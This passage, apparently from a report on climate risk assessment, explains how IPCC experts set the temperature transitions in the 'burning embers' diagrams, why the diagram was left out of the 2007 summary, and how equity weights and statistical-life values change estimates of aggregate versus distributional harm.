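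3. Each expert privately gave a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate for every transition, with reasons.
4. Everyone saw the results without names and could revise. Experts whose estimates stood out typically went back to the literature.
5. A facilitator led a discussion of each transition until the group reached consensus.

The private rounds come from the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately and revise after seeing anonymous results. The discussion draws on the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, in which a facilitator helps a small group reach a shared judgment. Anonymity makes it harder for one confident person to sway the others. Discussion is useful because experts who seem to disagree may be answering different questions. In the land report, the range for very high risk narrowed once the experts agreed on what counted as adaptation and as a limit to it.

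The experts' estimates don't always converge in the private rounds. For the stability of food supplies, they converged on the first and last transitions, but stayed about as far apart as before on the change from moderate to high risk. The group then settled on a range in discussion. Zommers and colleagues published the spread of estimates for this case, but the coloured bar doesn't show it.

A protocol also cannot supply the thresholds, which depend on value judgments, as they do for key risks. A risk that ruined every household in a country of 900,000 would count as moderate if it were judged only by the number of people harmed.

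### One transition with invented numbers

Suppose five experts must decide how much warming would raise the risk to a region's freshwater fisheries from moderate to high. The estimates below are invented. Each entry gives a range in degrees above pre-industrial temperatures, with the best estimate in brackets.

| Expert | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2–1.8 (1.5) | 1.2–1.8 (1.5) |
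| B | 1.3–2.0 (1.6) | 1.3–2.0 (1.6) |
| C | 1.5–2.2 (1.8) | 1.5–2.2 (1.8) |
| D | 1.4–2.1 (1.7) | 1.4–2.1 (1.7) |
| E | 2.2–3.5 (2.8) | 1.7–2.6 (2.1) |

After the first round, E sees that nobody else's best estimate is above 1.8 °C. E rereads the studies and notices that several assume people will restock the lakes, a form of adaptation the group had agreed to leave out. E's best estimate falls to 2.1 °C, and the gap between the highest and lowest best estimates shrinks from 1.3 °C to 0.6 °C. The numbers would look the same if E had revised only to fit in, which is a good reason to ask experts to explain their estimates as well.

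In the discussion, the group still has to choose a range to publish. It has at least three options:

| Published range | What it covers | Plausible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2–2.6 °C | Every expert's full range | High |
| 1.5–2.1 °C | All five best estimates | Medium |
| 1.6–1.8 °C | Three of the five best estimates | Low |

The group settles on 1.5–2.1 °C, with a best estimate of 1.7 °C and medium confidence. It could have made a different choice from the same estimates. Zommers and colleagues describe the land report's experts looking for the same kind of compromise, because a narrow transition is more informative for policymakers but experts usually have less confidence in it.

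The choice of range changes what a government sees when it looks up 1.5 °C of warming, even though the five experts believe the same things in every case. With the widest range, the bar has already begun to turn red at that temperature. With the middle range it is just about to, and with the narrowest it is still plain yellow. A careful reader would treat the narrowest version with caution if it had a low confidence label, but most people will probably notice the colour first.

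The Sixth Assessment Report illustrates this trade-off. It states with high confidence that the transition to high risk from extreme weather is complete by 1.5 °C, but at medium confidence the upper end would be 1.3 °C. A confidence level therefore means little without the width of the range it belongs to. Low confidence may reflect thin evidence or an attempt to be precise.

### Scoring the sea and polling the experts

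The IPCC's 2019 report on the ocean and frozen regions assessed the risk from rising seas differently. Eight authors scored nine metrics, including flooding, erosion, the density of buildings and other assets, and the state of natural buffers such as reefs. They scored these for rich coastal cities, large farming deltas, urban atolls and Arctic communities, both at present and under three possible sea level rises by 2100, of 43, 84 and 110 cm.

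Hazards and vulnerability added points, while responses such as sea walls, restored ecosystems or relocation subtracted them. Totals could range from 0 to 75, and the authors divided this scale into nine levels of risk, from undetectable to extremely high. They scored each place twice, once with modest adaptation and once with the most it could achieve under few financial or political constraints.

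With scores, a reader can see what raised a risk's rating. But the authors didn't use several rounds of independent estimates, which leaves less of a record of where they disagreed. Zommers and colleagues also want researchers to test how well the totals track actual risk. Adding points also involves weighting. A small Arctic settlement presumably scores lower than Shanghai on the density of assets, though its residents may have just as much to lose.

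The Sixth Assessment Report used a shortened version of the land report's method for its five reasons for concern. *Key Risks across Sectors and Regions Supplementary Material*, by O'Neill, van Aalst and colleagues, describes the procedure. Each team first agreed what its category covered and assumed little or no adaptation. Each expert then filled in a form alone. For each transition, they gave the lowest and highest temperatures in which they had at least medium confidence, and a best estimate that they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. After seeing the anonymous results, the experts met online and debated them under their own names.

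The organisers asked the experts to reach consensus by acting as a "rational impartial observer", who would weigh everyone's knowledge without favouring any one person's view. This is sensible advice for estimating the height of a flood, but it is harder to follow for a category as mixed as unique and threatened systems, because experts can be impartial and still disagree about how much each part should count. Some had filled in the form only for the parts they knew best, so the group had to discuss how to combine the parts.

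According to the IPCC, the experts also gave less weight to risks that develop only over very long periods than to those that arrive quickly, although very large or irreversible changes could still matter a great deal. Giving slower risks less weight is partly a value judgment, as is the choice of a time horizon.

Other chapter authors who had not taken part then reviewed the results, but the IPCC left the experts' temperatures unchanged. O'Neill and colleagues list them in degrees above 1850–1900. The best estimate is in brackets, followed by the confidence level:

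| Category | Undetectable to moderate | Moderate to high | High to very high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique and threatened systems | 0.4–0.7 (0.5), very high | 0.7–1.2 (0.9), very high | 1.2–2.0 (1.5), high |
| Extreme weather events | 0.5–0.7 (0.5), very high | 1.0–1.5 (1.2), high | 1.8–2.5 (2.0), medium |
| Distribution of impacts | 0.7–1.0 (0.8), high | 1.5–2.0 (1.8), medium | 2.0–3.5 (3.0), medium |
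| Global aggregate impacts | 1.0–1.5 (1.3), medium | 1.5–2.5 (2.0), medium | 2.5–4.5 (2.7–3.7), medium |
| Large-scale singular events | 0.7–1.0 (0.9), high | 1.5–2.5 (2.0), medium | 2.5–4.0 (none), low |

The experts gave a range instead of a single best estimate for the last transition in aggregate impacts, and no best estimate at all for singular events.

The experts were most confident where they could rely on observed damage instead of projections. They started the first transition for unique systems at 0.4 °C because researchers had first detected damage to coral reefs in the 1980s, when the world had warmed by about that much. Their best estimate for high risk is 0.9 °C, roughly the warming in 2014–2017, when damage to reefs increased sharply. In 2015 and 2016, half the coral in shallow reefs along the northern and central Great Barrier Reef died. Average warming over 2014–2023 was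 about 1.2 °C, which puts the first two categories at or past the best estimate for high risk.

### Why the transitions moved

These temperatures are much lower than those in the 2001 report. Zommers and colleagues cite a comparison in which the mean centre of the transition from moderate to high risk fell from 2.85 °C in 2001 to 1.5 °C in 2007. For large-scale singular events alone, the temperature at which risk becomes high fell from about 5.5 °C in 2001 to below 2 °C in the 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming. An outsider could reasonably ask whether the climate had proved more dangerous or the experts had become more worried.

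New evidence explains much of the change for singular events. Between the 2007 and 2014 reports, scientists found that ice sheets had shrunk during the last warm period between ice ages, when the world was no more than 2 °C warmer than in pre-industrial times. Later observations suggested that the West Antarctic ice sheet was already in the early stages of an unstable retreat. The 2018 report also considered a slowdown in the Atlantic's overturning current. Anyone who had thought ice sheets were safe until about 5 °C had good reason to change their mind.

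Changing how a risk is defined can change its rating. The Fifth Assessment Report rated the risk from extreme weather lower at small amounts of warming, probably in part because it required authors to attribute impacts to climate change. Zommers and colleagues also note that the early temperatures were rough, and warn against reading much into small differences.

The Sixth Assessment Report could place the change to moderate risk at 0.5 °C with very high confidence because attribution research had advanced. Earlier reports had mostly treated more frequent or intense weather events as a stand-in for risk, while the Sixth also included some evidence about who was exposed and how vulnerable they were.

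A transition can also move because scientists revise their estimates of past warming. In the Sixth Assessment Report, the transition to moderate risk for the distribution of impacts was 0.2 °C higher than in the Fifth. This was partly because scientists had revised their estimate of how much the world had warmed by 1986–2005, which changed the temperature matched to the same observed harm, and partly because researchers had since observed the effects of further warming. Such corrections are usually small. Marbaix and colleagues put the general revision of past warming between the two reports at 0.08 °C, whereas several transitions moved by roughly 1 °C, which the IPCC attributes to new evidence.

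The effect of changing the authors is the hardest to isolate. Zommers and colleagues say a full account of the causes was beyond their review, but they think better science and a broader literature explain most of the movement. Smith and colleagues gave specific reasons for their changes after the 2007 assessment, including better information about vulnerable regions, especially in Africa. These are good reasons to lower a transition, but they don't show by how much.

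The drop between 2001 and 2007 is the least certain case, because new evidence and seventeen new authors arrived together, and neither team used a documented protocol. Giving two separate panels the same studies and definitions could measure the effect of authorship. Without such a test, the ice-sheet transition deserves more trust than the average across all five categories, because we can at least identify the findings that moved it.

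### A database with missing reasons

Marbaix and colleagues' 2025 database makes the embers easier to compare. Almost 90% of them date from the sixth assessment cycle, when authors began to use the diagram widely for particular regions and systems. The main analysis covers 121 embers and leaves out the five reasons for concern and all cases with high adaptation.

Marbaix and colleagues found that half of these risks become high by 2 °C in the regional assessments and by 2.3 °C in the global ones. To check whether chapters with many embers were skewing the result, they gave each chapter the same total weight, and the result barely changed. Adaptation made more difference. Excluding risks to ecosystems, the median risk level at 2 °C was high with little adaptation and moderate with a lot. That comparison is rough, because fewer than a third of the risks had estimates for more than one level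 of adaptation.

Gaps in coverage are harder to fix by reweighting. Regional embers cover Africa, Europe, North America, Australasia, the Mediterranean and the polar regions, but not Asia or South America. A missing ember does not indicate how safe a place is. Ecosystems account for 54 embers, by far the largest group, while infrastructure is the main subject of only six.

Marbaix and colleagues are most critical of how poorly the IPCC has recorded the reasons for transitions. The IPCC began publishing the underlying temperatures in 2018, so researchers had to read earlier ones off the diagrams, with an error of about 0.1 °C. The reasoning may not have been published at all. Some chapters explain each transition, while others discuss a risk at length and present its ember separately, without explaining the transitions. In some cases, only someone with the elicitation records could find out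 why the experts chose a particular temperature.

This loss matters because readers who know the health team's threshold for heat deaths, but disagree with it, can substitute another number and see what changes. Readers who see only "1.5 to 2 °C, medium confidence" can't tell whether the experts expected many deaths or had a low threshold for calling deaths severe. Marbaix and colleagues want future teams to write down, during the elicitation, what each ember covers and why each transition is where it is.

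### Would another panel draw the same bars?

Some of the sharpest criticism of the IPCC's use of expert judgment came from within the IPCC. In a 2016 paper, Michael Oppenheimer, the first author of the 2014 chapter on the reasons for concern, and two colleagues called it "application dependent, controversial and implemented differently across chapters and reports" (quoted by Zommers and colleagues). Oppenheimer and Gary Yohe had earlier called for a more formal method that would combine expert judgment with numerical models and show the full range of views, including disagreements.

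Smith and colleagues had defended the 2007 judgments on the grounds that they went through three rounds of IPCC review and governments approved them. Review can catch a claim that the literature doesn't support, but reviewers who see a proposed transition of 1.5 °C are checking whether it is defensible, and they might have found 1.8 °C just as defensible. So their approval doesn't show that a second team would have chosen the same number.

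Zommers and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They recommend that authors publish the protocol in advance, along with their tables of evidence, and keep the same thresholds from one report to the next. They also want a moderator who is neither a chapter author nor one of the experts to lead the discussions. The three coordinating lead authors for the Sixth Assessment Report's chapter co-wrote this review, so they soon had to use the more structured method they had proposed.

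They met part of the critics' demands. An outsider can now read the questions, definitions and instructions given to the experts, and could repeat the exercise. But the table of transitions contains only the consensus values, so a reader still can't see which experts would have preferred a different number, or how far it was from the consensus.

Other fields check experts more strictly. In the Classical Model, organisers first ask experts questions with known answers, then give more weight to the judgments of those who did well. The IPCC could use this to find out who judges the evidence on coral or crop yields accurately, but not who is right about where "high" risk begins, because no later measurement will supply that answer.

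The database provides the best evidence that the results are repeatable. When Marbaix and colleagues combined the separate embers for regions and systems, the bars closely resembled those for the distribution of impacts and for global aggregate impacts. They call this a partly independent check and acknowledge that some of the match may be luck. IPCC authors made both sets using similar definitions and overlapping literature, so the match is better evidence that the IPCC's judgments are consistent with each other than that an outside panel would agree with them.

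A stricter method also takes time from unpaid authors spread across many time zones. The Sixth Assessment Report's chapter on Central and South America included an embers diagram in its second draft, but the diagram was then deleted. The replies to reviewers cite difficulty in carrying out the expert elicitation.

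## How the diagram dropped out of the 2007 summary

IPCC authors had planned and dropped another diagram before the one for Central and South America. Early drafts of the Fourth Assessment Report had a placeholder for an updated version of the main burning embers diagram, but Working Group II's 2007 report included no update in either chapter 19 or the Summary for Policymakers. Some governments opposed the diagram, but so did some scientists, and its supporters put it forward very late. In 2009 the environmental news site Grist gave a simpler account, reporting that several countries had managed to remove "an alarming figure" from the report.

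### From placeholder to late proposal

Chapter 19 authors told Mahony and Hulme that they were reluctant to adopt the whole 2001 framework because they had a large and fast-growing literature to assess. They updated the five reasons for concern in the text, but some of them decided only towards the end of the writing that the diagram should be updated too.

Zommers and colleagues describe considerable debate during the report's preparation. Some people argued that choosing the categories and matching risk levels to temperatures both involved too much expert judgment. Zommers and colleagues don't identify these critics, who may have been scientists, government reviewers or both. The criticism had some merit, since the report's authors had no written protocol for setting the transitions.

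A government veto cannot explain why the diagram is missing from chapter 19, because the authors decide which figures a chapter contains. The summary is supposed to condense the chapters, and according to Mahony and Hulme, some delegations later objected on procedural grounds to including the diagram there because the chapter had no version of it.

Similar diagrams did appear elsewhere in the full report. One in chapter 4 used the embers' colour transitions to show risks to ecosystems, and the Technical Summary included a simpler version. So the IPCC had no general objection to the format.

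### The Brussels session

The best contemporary record of the approval session is *8th Session of IPCC Working Group II (WGII)* (2007) by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service whose writers observe the negotiations. Delegates and nearly 50 lead authors met in Brussels from 2 to 6 April 2007. After Germany, Austria and Spain asked for the diagram in plenary, a smaller group working on the tables of climate impacts first discussed it on Wednesday morning.

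Switzerland said the diagram was too vague. Italy wanted to include it because policymakers already knew the 2001 version. The United States asked for time to consider it and suggested putting it in the synthesis report, due that November. Spain replied that the two documents had different audiences. On Thursday the working group agreed to leave it out.

The delegates also argued about what such a diagram was for. The draft summary explained that assessing key vulnerabilities could help decision-makers identify levels of climate change that might amount to dangerous interference. The United States, supported by Saudi Arabia, wanted to delete this explanation. A lead author pointed out that the working group had a mandate to address Article 2. The delegates accepted a British compromise, which referred to making "appropriate responses to the risks of climate change" and didn't mention the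 treaty.

### Who opposed it

Andrew Revkin, who wrote about the episode for the New York Times in 2009, identified the countries most often named in connection with it. In a passage that Grist quoted, he attributed the main opposition to officials from the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. Stephen Schneider, one of the chapter's coordinating lead authors, told Revkin, in a remark quoted by Mahony and Hulme, that "four fossil fuel dependent countries accepted the text but refused the figure", apparently because it was "too much of a judgment".

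These are recollections from people who wanted the diagram published, and both reached the public through Revkin, so they aren't two independent sources. Of the objections they describe, only the American one also appears in the bulletin's account of the dispute. The only other objector the bulletin names is Switzerland, which is hard to describe as dependent on fossil fuels. But the bulletin condenses four days of talks into a few pages and doesn't identify who spoke against the diagram on Thursday, so China, Russia and Saudi Arabia could have opposed it in the talks or in private.

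The authors may also have conflated two disputes. The group that discussed the embers diagram was also negotiating a large table of impacts by sector. According to the bulletin, Saudi Arabia, China, Russia and Libya opposed showing emissions scenarios beside those impacts, and the scenarios were removed. An Associated Press report, reposted in *Science and politics* (2007), described delegates removing parts of a "key chart" of the effects of each degree of warming. That description fits the table much better than the embers. The report quoted an unnamed participant saying "The authors lost", which a later reader could easily think was about the diagram.

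The authors' memories are also consistent with scientific opposition. *Climate 'Embers' Burning Brighter* (2009), a news item that drew on interviews with lead authors, attributed the resistance to some scientists who thought the bars too vague or subjective and some governments that found them too unnerving. Mahony and Hulme, who interviewed participants in 2011, concluded that government protests, a tight timetable and objections from within the working group's leadership all contributed.

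It is therefore inaccurate to say that governments removed the diagram from the chapter, and misleading to say that they removed it from the summary. The diagram seems to have entered the negotiations on the third day as a proposed addition. Some governments wanted it, and at least two objected. Since the session worked by consensus, a few determined opponents could have kept it out. It is fair to say that governments declined to include the diagram, if one adds that the authors had left it out of their own chapter.

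### What approval does to figures

The embers were one of several figures in dispute that week. Coleen Vogel, who took part, told the Mail & Guardian that anyone who wanted to include a table had to negotiate it "word by word". Earth Negotiations Bulletin gives enough detail to compare what happened to five of them:

| Figure | Objection or difficulty | Outcome in the April summary |
|---|---|---|
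| Map of observed changes | White areas could mean no data or no change | Clarified and kept |
| Impacts by sector | Disputes over numbers, confidence levels and emissions scenarios | Kept after at least eight drafts, without the scenarios |
| Impacts by region | Too little time to finish it | Dropped |
| Changes in water runoff | Percentages made the Sahara look much wetter | Redrawn, then dropped |
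| Burning embers | Too vague, or better suited to the synthesis report | Not added |

Some of these objections improved the figures. A large percentage increase in runoff means little in a desert, because deserts have so little water to begin with. The authors admitted that their models also gave conflicting results for the Sahara, and they returned with a map in millimetres per day. Mali still wanted to delete it, many others wanted to keep it, and the summary was published without a map.

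Consensus makes it easier to delete something than to keep it. On the last morning, the United States asked to cut a list of the systems, sectors and regions that climate change would probably affect most. The American delegate did not dispute the list's substance, but said its points appeared elsewhere and time was short. At least ten countries wanted to keep the list, and France complained about removing text at the request of one or two delegations, but the list was still cut. Figures are especially vulnerable because delegates who can't agree on one part may have to drop the whole figure, whereas they can usually shorten a paragraph.

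### "Stronger" in Valencia

In November governments met in Valencia to approve the synthesis report, where the United States had suggested putting the diagram. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *27th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-27)* (2007) describes a contact group on the reasons for concern that met seven times in four days. This time the United States questioned whether the section belonged in the agreed outline and whether the contact group had a mandate to discuss it. Germany, Austria, Belgium and Britain defended the section as relevant to policy.

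Belgium asked for a figure comparing past reasons for concern with later ones. According to the bulletin, the authors replied that such a figure would be difficult to produce. Delegates agreed to use the ecosystem diagram from the Technical Summary instead, on the grounds that it covered the same point. However, the bulletin's list of figures in the approved summary doesn't include that diagram.

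The summary left out the diagram, but governments approved a statement that the five reasons for concern were "stronger" than in the Third Assessment Report. They also kept a reference to Article 2, although they had removed one from the Brussels summary seven months earlier.

Governments bargained at length over the wording. On unique and threatened systems, South Africa proposed saying that confidence in significant risks at 1–2 °C above 1990 had risen "from medium to high". China objected to stating a confidence level, and the approved wording was "confidence has increased". The United States had "long-term and irreversible impacts" removed from the heading on large-scale events, but failed to remove a reference to extinctions. Colombia and South Africa were disappointed to lose the statement that those in the weakest economic position are often the most vulnerable to climate damage.

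Delegates also returned to the map of water runoff. Saudi Arabia, India, China and the United States opposed a revised version, while Australia warned that withholding it would damage the IPCC's credibility. Delegates moved the map to the longer report and approved a sentence in the summary stating with high confidence that some areas, including the Mediterranean basin, would suffer a decrease in water resources.

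### Why words were easier to accept

Two governments can agree that a risk is "stronger" than it was in 2001 without agreeing on how strong it is, but the burning embers diagram doesn't allow this. Mahony and Hulme point out that the format required the IPCC authors to tie impacts to specific temperatures even where the literature was sparse. To redraw the five bars, the IPCC authors had to give the temperature at which each colour now began, and a reader could then check a government's preferred limit against every bar.

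Wording is also easier to compromise on than a diagram. In Brussels, China questioned a statement that "more than 90%" of the observed changes in 29,000 data series were consistent with warming, and the delegates settled on "more than 89%". In Valencia, they changed the "greatest" risk to a "greater" one. They could in principle have moved the start of the red by a tenth of a degree in the same way, but the authors would then have had to defend a bar they had not judged to be right.

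A figure also makes a change over time much easier to see. A busy minister might miss the word "stronger" in the middle of a long section of the synthesis summary, but would readily notice two sets of bars side by side with more red in the second. *The Politics of Approval* describes how sentences and figures from the summaries end up in ministers' speeches, media coverage and negotiations, so delegates had reason to care about which picture would circulate.

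Governments that suspected that the colours were a judgment about danger could have quoted Schneider himself. Mahony's doctoral thesis cites a 2005 article in which Schneider and Michael Mastrandrea treated the colour gradient as an estimate of "societal perceptions of danger" as well as of physical impacts. If the colours show how much danger people perceive, a government could reasonably object that the IPCC had not measured those perceptions. Schneider was a coordinating lead author of the chapter, though the diagram's other authors didn't necessarily share his interpretation.

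The scope and origin of the embers diagram seem to have bothered at least some delegations more than its red colouring did. In Valencia, governments were willing to use the ecosystem diagram, which had the same kind of colour transitions but covered a narrower subject and came from a Technical Summary they had already accepted.

### The journal version and the return in 2014

Smith and colleagues, most of whom had written the chapter, published the updated diagram in 2009 in the peer-reviewed Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. They put the 2001 bars beside the new ones, in which the higher levels of risk began at lower temperatures. The most noticeable difference is how much further down the red extends. Mahony and Hulme caution that this shows a change in scientists' understanding and judgment, not in the risks themselves.

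The new diagram had a different standing from the IPCC's own. Smith and colleagues defended it by citing government approval, but governments had approved only the sentences in the 2007 summaries, and nobody can work out from the word "stronger" at what temperature a bar should turn red. The authors and the journal's reviewers backed the temperatures in the diagram, but no government had accepted them.

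The diagram returned to the IPCC's reports in 2014, in both chapter 19 and the Working Group II Summary for Policymakers. By then the authors were working more systematically, which partly answered the complaint about too much judgment. Because the diagram was now in the chapter, the procedural objection from 2007 no longer applied. It is hard to say how much either change influenced governments, since seven years had passed and many of the delegates were probably different.

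### The figures governments did remove

It is accurate to say that governments removed the income-group emission figures from the Working Group III summary two weeks later, because those figures were in the draft. Climate Home News' *Saudis accused of deleting part of UN climate science report* relays the account of John Broome, a philosopher and one of the report's authors. He wrote that a coalition led by Saudi Arabia insisted on deleting every such figure in the early hours of 12 April. Other countries objected strongly, but they couldn't keep the figures without consensus. Delegates then rejected a series of alternative texts.

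Broome's account is also one participant's recollection, but the deletion isn't in dispute. The 2014 figures showed measured emissions, a different subject from the embers, and relied on far less expert judgment. The quarrel was over how to group the countries. Middle-income countries could expect richer ones to use the figures against them in the next climate negotiations. A figure can apparently run into trouble in an approval session even when its data are solid.

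Governments can have legitimate reasons to object. *The Politics of Approval* reports that 14 countries supplied 60% of the authors who drafted the summaries for the Fifth and Sixth Assessment Reports, and that the United States, Germany and Britain alone supplied about a third. In the approval session, developing countries can contest framings written mostly elsewhere. Grouping countries by income is one such framing, since grouping them by past emissions or emissions per person would suggest different answers about who should act.

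Governments still did not control the full report line by line in 2023, when China, the United States and Saudi Arabia were among the countries that secured significant changes to that year's summary (The Japan Times, 2023). Approval therefore limits what the IPCC can say with every government's assent, but authors control the chapters and can publish in journals. If the authors had put the updated embers diagram in chapter 19, governments could still have kept it out of the summary, but readers would have had it in 2007 instead of 2009.

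## Total harm or who is harmed

In their 2009 update of the burning embers diagram, Smith and colleagues wrote that people in the weakest economic position are often the most vulnerable to climate change. This matters much more to someone who judges danger by who bears the harm than to someone who judges it by the worldwide total. The reasons for concern include a category for each approach, *distribution of impacts* and *global aggregate impacts*. The same evidence can make climate change look dangerous at a lower temperature in the first category than in the second.

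### Two bars from one literature

In 2001 both bars turned from yellow to red between 2 and 3 °C above 1990, but they differed at lower temperatures. In *Impacts, Adaptation and Vulnerability*, the IPCC's Working Group II put the first adverse effects on distribution at a small warming, up to about 2 °C, and the first adverse aggregate effects at 2–3 °C. The bars' captions, which Smith and colleagues reprinted in 2009, help explain the difference. At low warming, the distribution caption describes some regions losing and others gaining, so losses in some places are enough to raise concern. The aggregate caption describes market effects that could be positive or negative, with a majority of people worse off. Gains in rich countries could cancel those people's losses in the aggregate.

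The table below gives the 2001 temperatures, converted to the pre-industrial baseline, next to those in the Sixth Assessment Report.

| Change in risk | Distribution of impacts | Global aggregate impacts |
|---|---|---|
| 2001: adverse effects begin | Below about 2.6 °C | 2.6–3.6 °C |
| 2001: yellow to red | 2.6–3.6 °C | 2.6–3.6 °C |
| Sixth report: undetectable to moderate | 0.7–1.0 °C | 1.0–1.5 °C |
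| Sixth report: moderate to high | 1.5–2.0 °C | 1.5–2.5 °C |
| Sixth report: high to very high | 2.0–3.5 °C | 2.5–4.5 °C |

The choice between the two approaches can still matter, even though their best estimates for the change to high risk are only 0.2 °C apart. At 2 °C, that change is complete for the distribution of impacts but only about halfway for aggregate impacts.

But the IPCC has also changed what it counts in the aggregate category. In 2009, Smith and colleagues based the category mainly on money. The Sixth Assessment Report gave a lot of weight to species and ecosystems, and it started the first transition at 1.0 °C because of observed damage to biodiversity. Economic estimates still varied widely, even for the effects of today's warming. Someone who cares only about total monetary damage therefore can't use the current bar to find the level of warming they would consider dangerous.

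The distribution bar also adds up harm to some extent. The IPCC based it largely on differences between countries and regions, because few studies were detailed enough to show inequality within them. National averages can hide that inequality. In the 2001 chapter, Smith and colleagues cited research which found that residents of American inner cities, where more people have low incomes, faced a higher risk of dying from heat than other Americans.

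### How a gain becomes a loss

Suppose a small amount of warming affects two groups of a billion people each. People in the first group earn $50,000 a year and gain 1%, or $500 each. People in the second earn $5,000 and lose 5%, or $250 each. The first group gains $500 billion and the second loses $250 billion, for a net gain of $250 billion.

This sum treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone, although losing $250 is much harder on someone who earns $5,000. One standard way of comparing such situations, which the IPCC traced to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, is to prefer the one with the larger sum of people's well-being. Economists can convert money into well-being using *equity weights*, which multiply each person's gain or loss by a number that is higher for people with lower incomes.

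A common weight is the average income divided by the person's own. The average here is $27,500, so the weight is 0.55 for the richer group and 5.5 for the poorer one. The weighted gain is $275 billion and the weighted loss is $1,375 billion, so the total is now a loss of $1,100 billion, although nobody's income has changed.

The general formula is:

Total = Σ *n*ᵢ × (*ȳ* / *y*ᵢ)^ε × Δ*y*ᵢ

For each group *i*, *n* is the number of people, *y* is their income and Δ*y* is each person's gain or loss. *ȳ* is the average income of everyone. ε (epsilon) sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as a person gets richer. When ε is zero, a dollar counts the same for everyone, and when it is one, losing 1% of income counts the same whatever the person's income. The table shows the example at different values of ε.

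| ε | Weight for the richer group | Weight for the poorer group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Gain of $250 billion |
| 0.3 | 0.84 | 1.67 | About zero |
| 1 | 0.55 | 5.5 | Loss of $1,100 billion |
| 2 | 0.30 | 30.25 | Loss of about $7,400 billion |

Anyone who sets ε above about 0.3 will see this warming as harmful overall. Economists have tried to estimate ε from people's behaviour, such as how much they would pay to avoid a risk to their income. But ε can also express how much someone objects to inequality, and no study of behaviour can determine that.

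The weighted total also depends on whose dollar is the unit. The formula above uses the dollar of a person with average income. If we use a rich person's dollar instead, the weights at ε = 1 become 1 and 10, and the loss rises to $2,000 billion. With a poor person's dollar, it falls to $200 billion. The result is a loss in all three cases, but its size varies tenfold. An analyst who compares a weighted loss with the cost of cutting emissions therefore has to weight that cost in the same way, according to who pays it.

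Richard Tol's estimates for 1 °C of warming, which Smith and colleagues included in the 2001 chapter, show how much the method can matter with real studies. Tol estimated that North America would gain 3.4% of its output and Africa would lose 4.1%. He then calculated the world total in three ways:

| Method | World total |
|---|---|
| Plain sum of regional outputs | Gain of 2.3% |
| Equity weights | Gain of 0.2% |
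| World average prices | Loss of 2.7% |

The second and third methods both correct for differences in income, but one shows a global gain and the other a global loss. Smith and colleagues had very low confidence in the individual numbers, and Tol's margins of error are large enough to make the 0.2% gain indistinguishable from zero. Even so, his best estimates differ by five percentage points, partly because of how he added up the harm. The IPCC reached a similar conclusion for higher temperatures, that giving more weight to poorer countries could turn the total negative at medium warming.

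### The price of a life in 1995

The most bitter argument about totals was over deaths. Economists price them with the *value of a statistical life*, which they derive from what people would pay to reduce their own risk of dying. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $10 to lower that risk by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $1 million to prevent, on average, one death, so the value of a statistical life is $1 million. In a country where people earn a tenth as much and would pay only $1 each, it is $100,000.

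The figure is lower for the poorer country because people there have less money to spend on safety, and an analyst can use it without believing that they matter less. But in a worldwide total, it makes a death in the poorer country count for a tenth as much as one in the richer country.

The damage chapter of the Second Assessment Report, led by the economist David Pearce, used values that varied between countries in this way. It estimated that a doubling of carbon dioxide would reduce world output by 1.5–2.0%, with losses of 1.0–1.5% in developed countries and 2–9% in developing ones.

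Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a London pressure group, alerted developing countries to the valuations before the first Conference of the Parties in the spring of 1995. According to Global Dashboard's *How much is a life worth?*, India's delegation rejected the analysis as "absurd and discriminatory" and urged others to do the same. A group of scientists wrote to the journal Nature asking for the chapter to be dropped.

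Meyer also objected to how governments might use the total. He told reporters that the chapter put the damage at up to 2% of world output, while preventing it would cost more than 2%. According to New Scientist's *Global row over value of human life* (1995), he thought this amounted to advising governments that doing little was cheaper. Pearce denied this, saying there was "plenty in our chapter to justify action". He also defended the values, which came from studies in different countries.

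Pearce was right that the total was not a recommendation, and comparing two totals is a poor way to choose a policy anyway, because the first cuts in emissions may cost far less than the damage they prevent. But Meyer had noticed that the two totals were so close that valuing deaths in poor countries more highly could reverse the comparison. Few ministers who saw only the percentages would have known that. Meyer and Cooper (1995) redid the calculation in *A Recalculation of the Social Costs of Climate Change*, after receiving extensive comments on a draft from Samuel Fankhauser and Tol, two of the economists who had produced such estimates.

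Accounts differ on how the dispute ended. Global Dashboard reports that developing countries blocked the report in plenary and that the authors had to redo the analysis, which delayed the report by six months. According to *Debate over value of a statistical life* (2010), the valuations stayed in the full report, and the dispute concerned the Summary for Policymakers, from which the lead author formally dissented. Working Group III's 2001 IPCC report, *Mitigation*, fits the second account better, because it refers readers to the published chapter for the values that caused the controversy. In the summary, governments approved a statement that there was no consensus on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries.

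In 2001, according to its 2007 report, the IPCC recommended that studies putting a price on lives use a uniform value based on average world income, so as to treat all human beings as equal. Working Group III described using an average value for everyone as a special case of weighting by income. In the earlier example, if the richer group values a statistical life at $1 million and the poorer group at $100,000, multiplying by the weights of 0.55 and 5.5 gives $550,000 for both, which is the average of the two values.

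Given this recommendation, Global Dashboard's claim that nobody has dared touch the issue since seems exaggerated. But the IPCC's economics did change, moving from cost-benefit analysis in 1995 to broader analyses of uncertainty in 2001 and 2007, according to the editorial *The Economics of Avoiding Dangerous Climate Change*.

### Counting people instead of money

Counting the people affected requires no prices and gives everyone the same weight. The 2001 finding that a small warming would harm most people came from such a count. It compared the populations of regions expected to lose with those of regions expected to gain, and was by its own description "back-of-the-envelope". It also counted everyone in a losing region as harmed.

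Later studies estimated how many people would be exposed to particular hazards. The figures below all appear in the Sixth Assessment Report:

| Warming | Estimated exposure |
|---|---|
| 1 °C | 2.3 times as many people affected by six kinds of extreme event as in pre-industrial times |
| 1.5 °C | Share of people exposed to flooding up by 24%; about 40% of megacities with at least one day a year that feels hotter than 40.6 °C |
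| 2 °C | Share of people exposed to flooding up by 30%; exposure to risks in several sectors about double that at 1.5 °C |
| 2.7 °C | About 65% of megacities with such a day |
| 4 °C | Close to 80% of megacities with such a day; 4 billion people exposed to physical water scarcity |

The rows come from studies with different methods, so they don't form a single curve. They also measure exposure, not harm. A day that feels like 41 °C is unpleasant for someone in an air-conditioned office but can kill someone who works outside.

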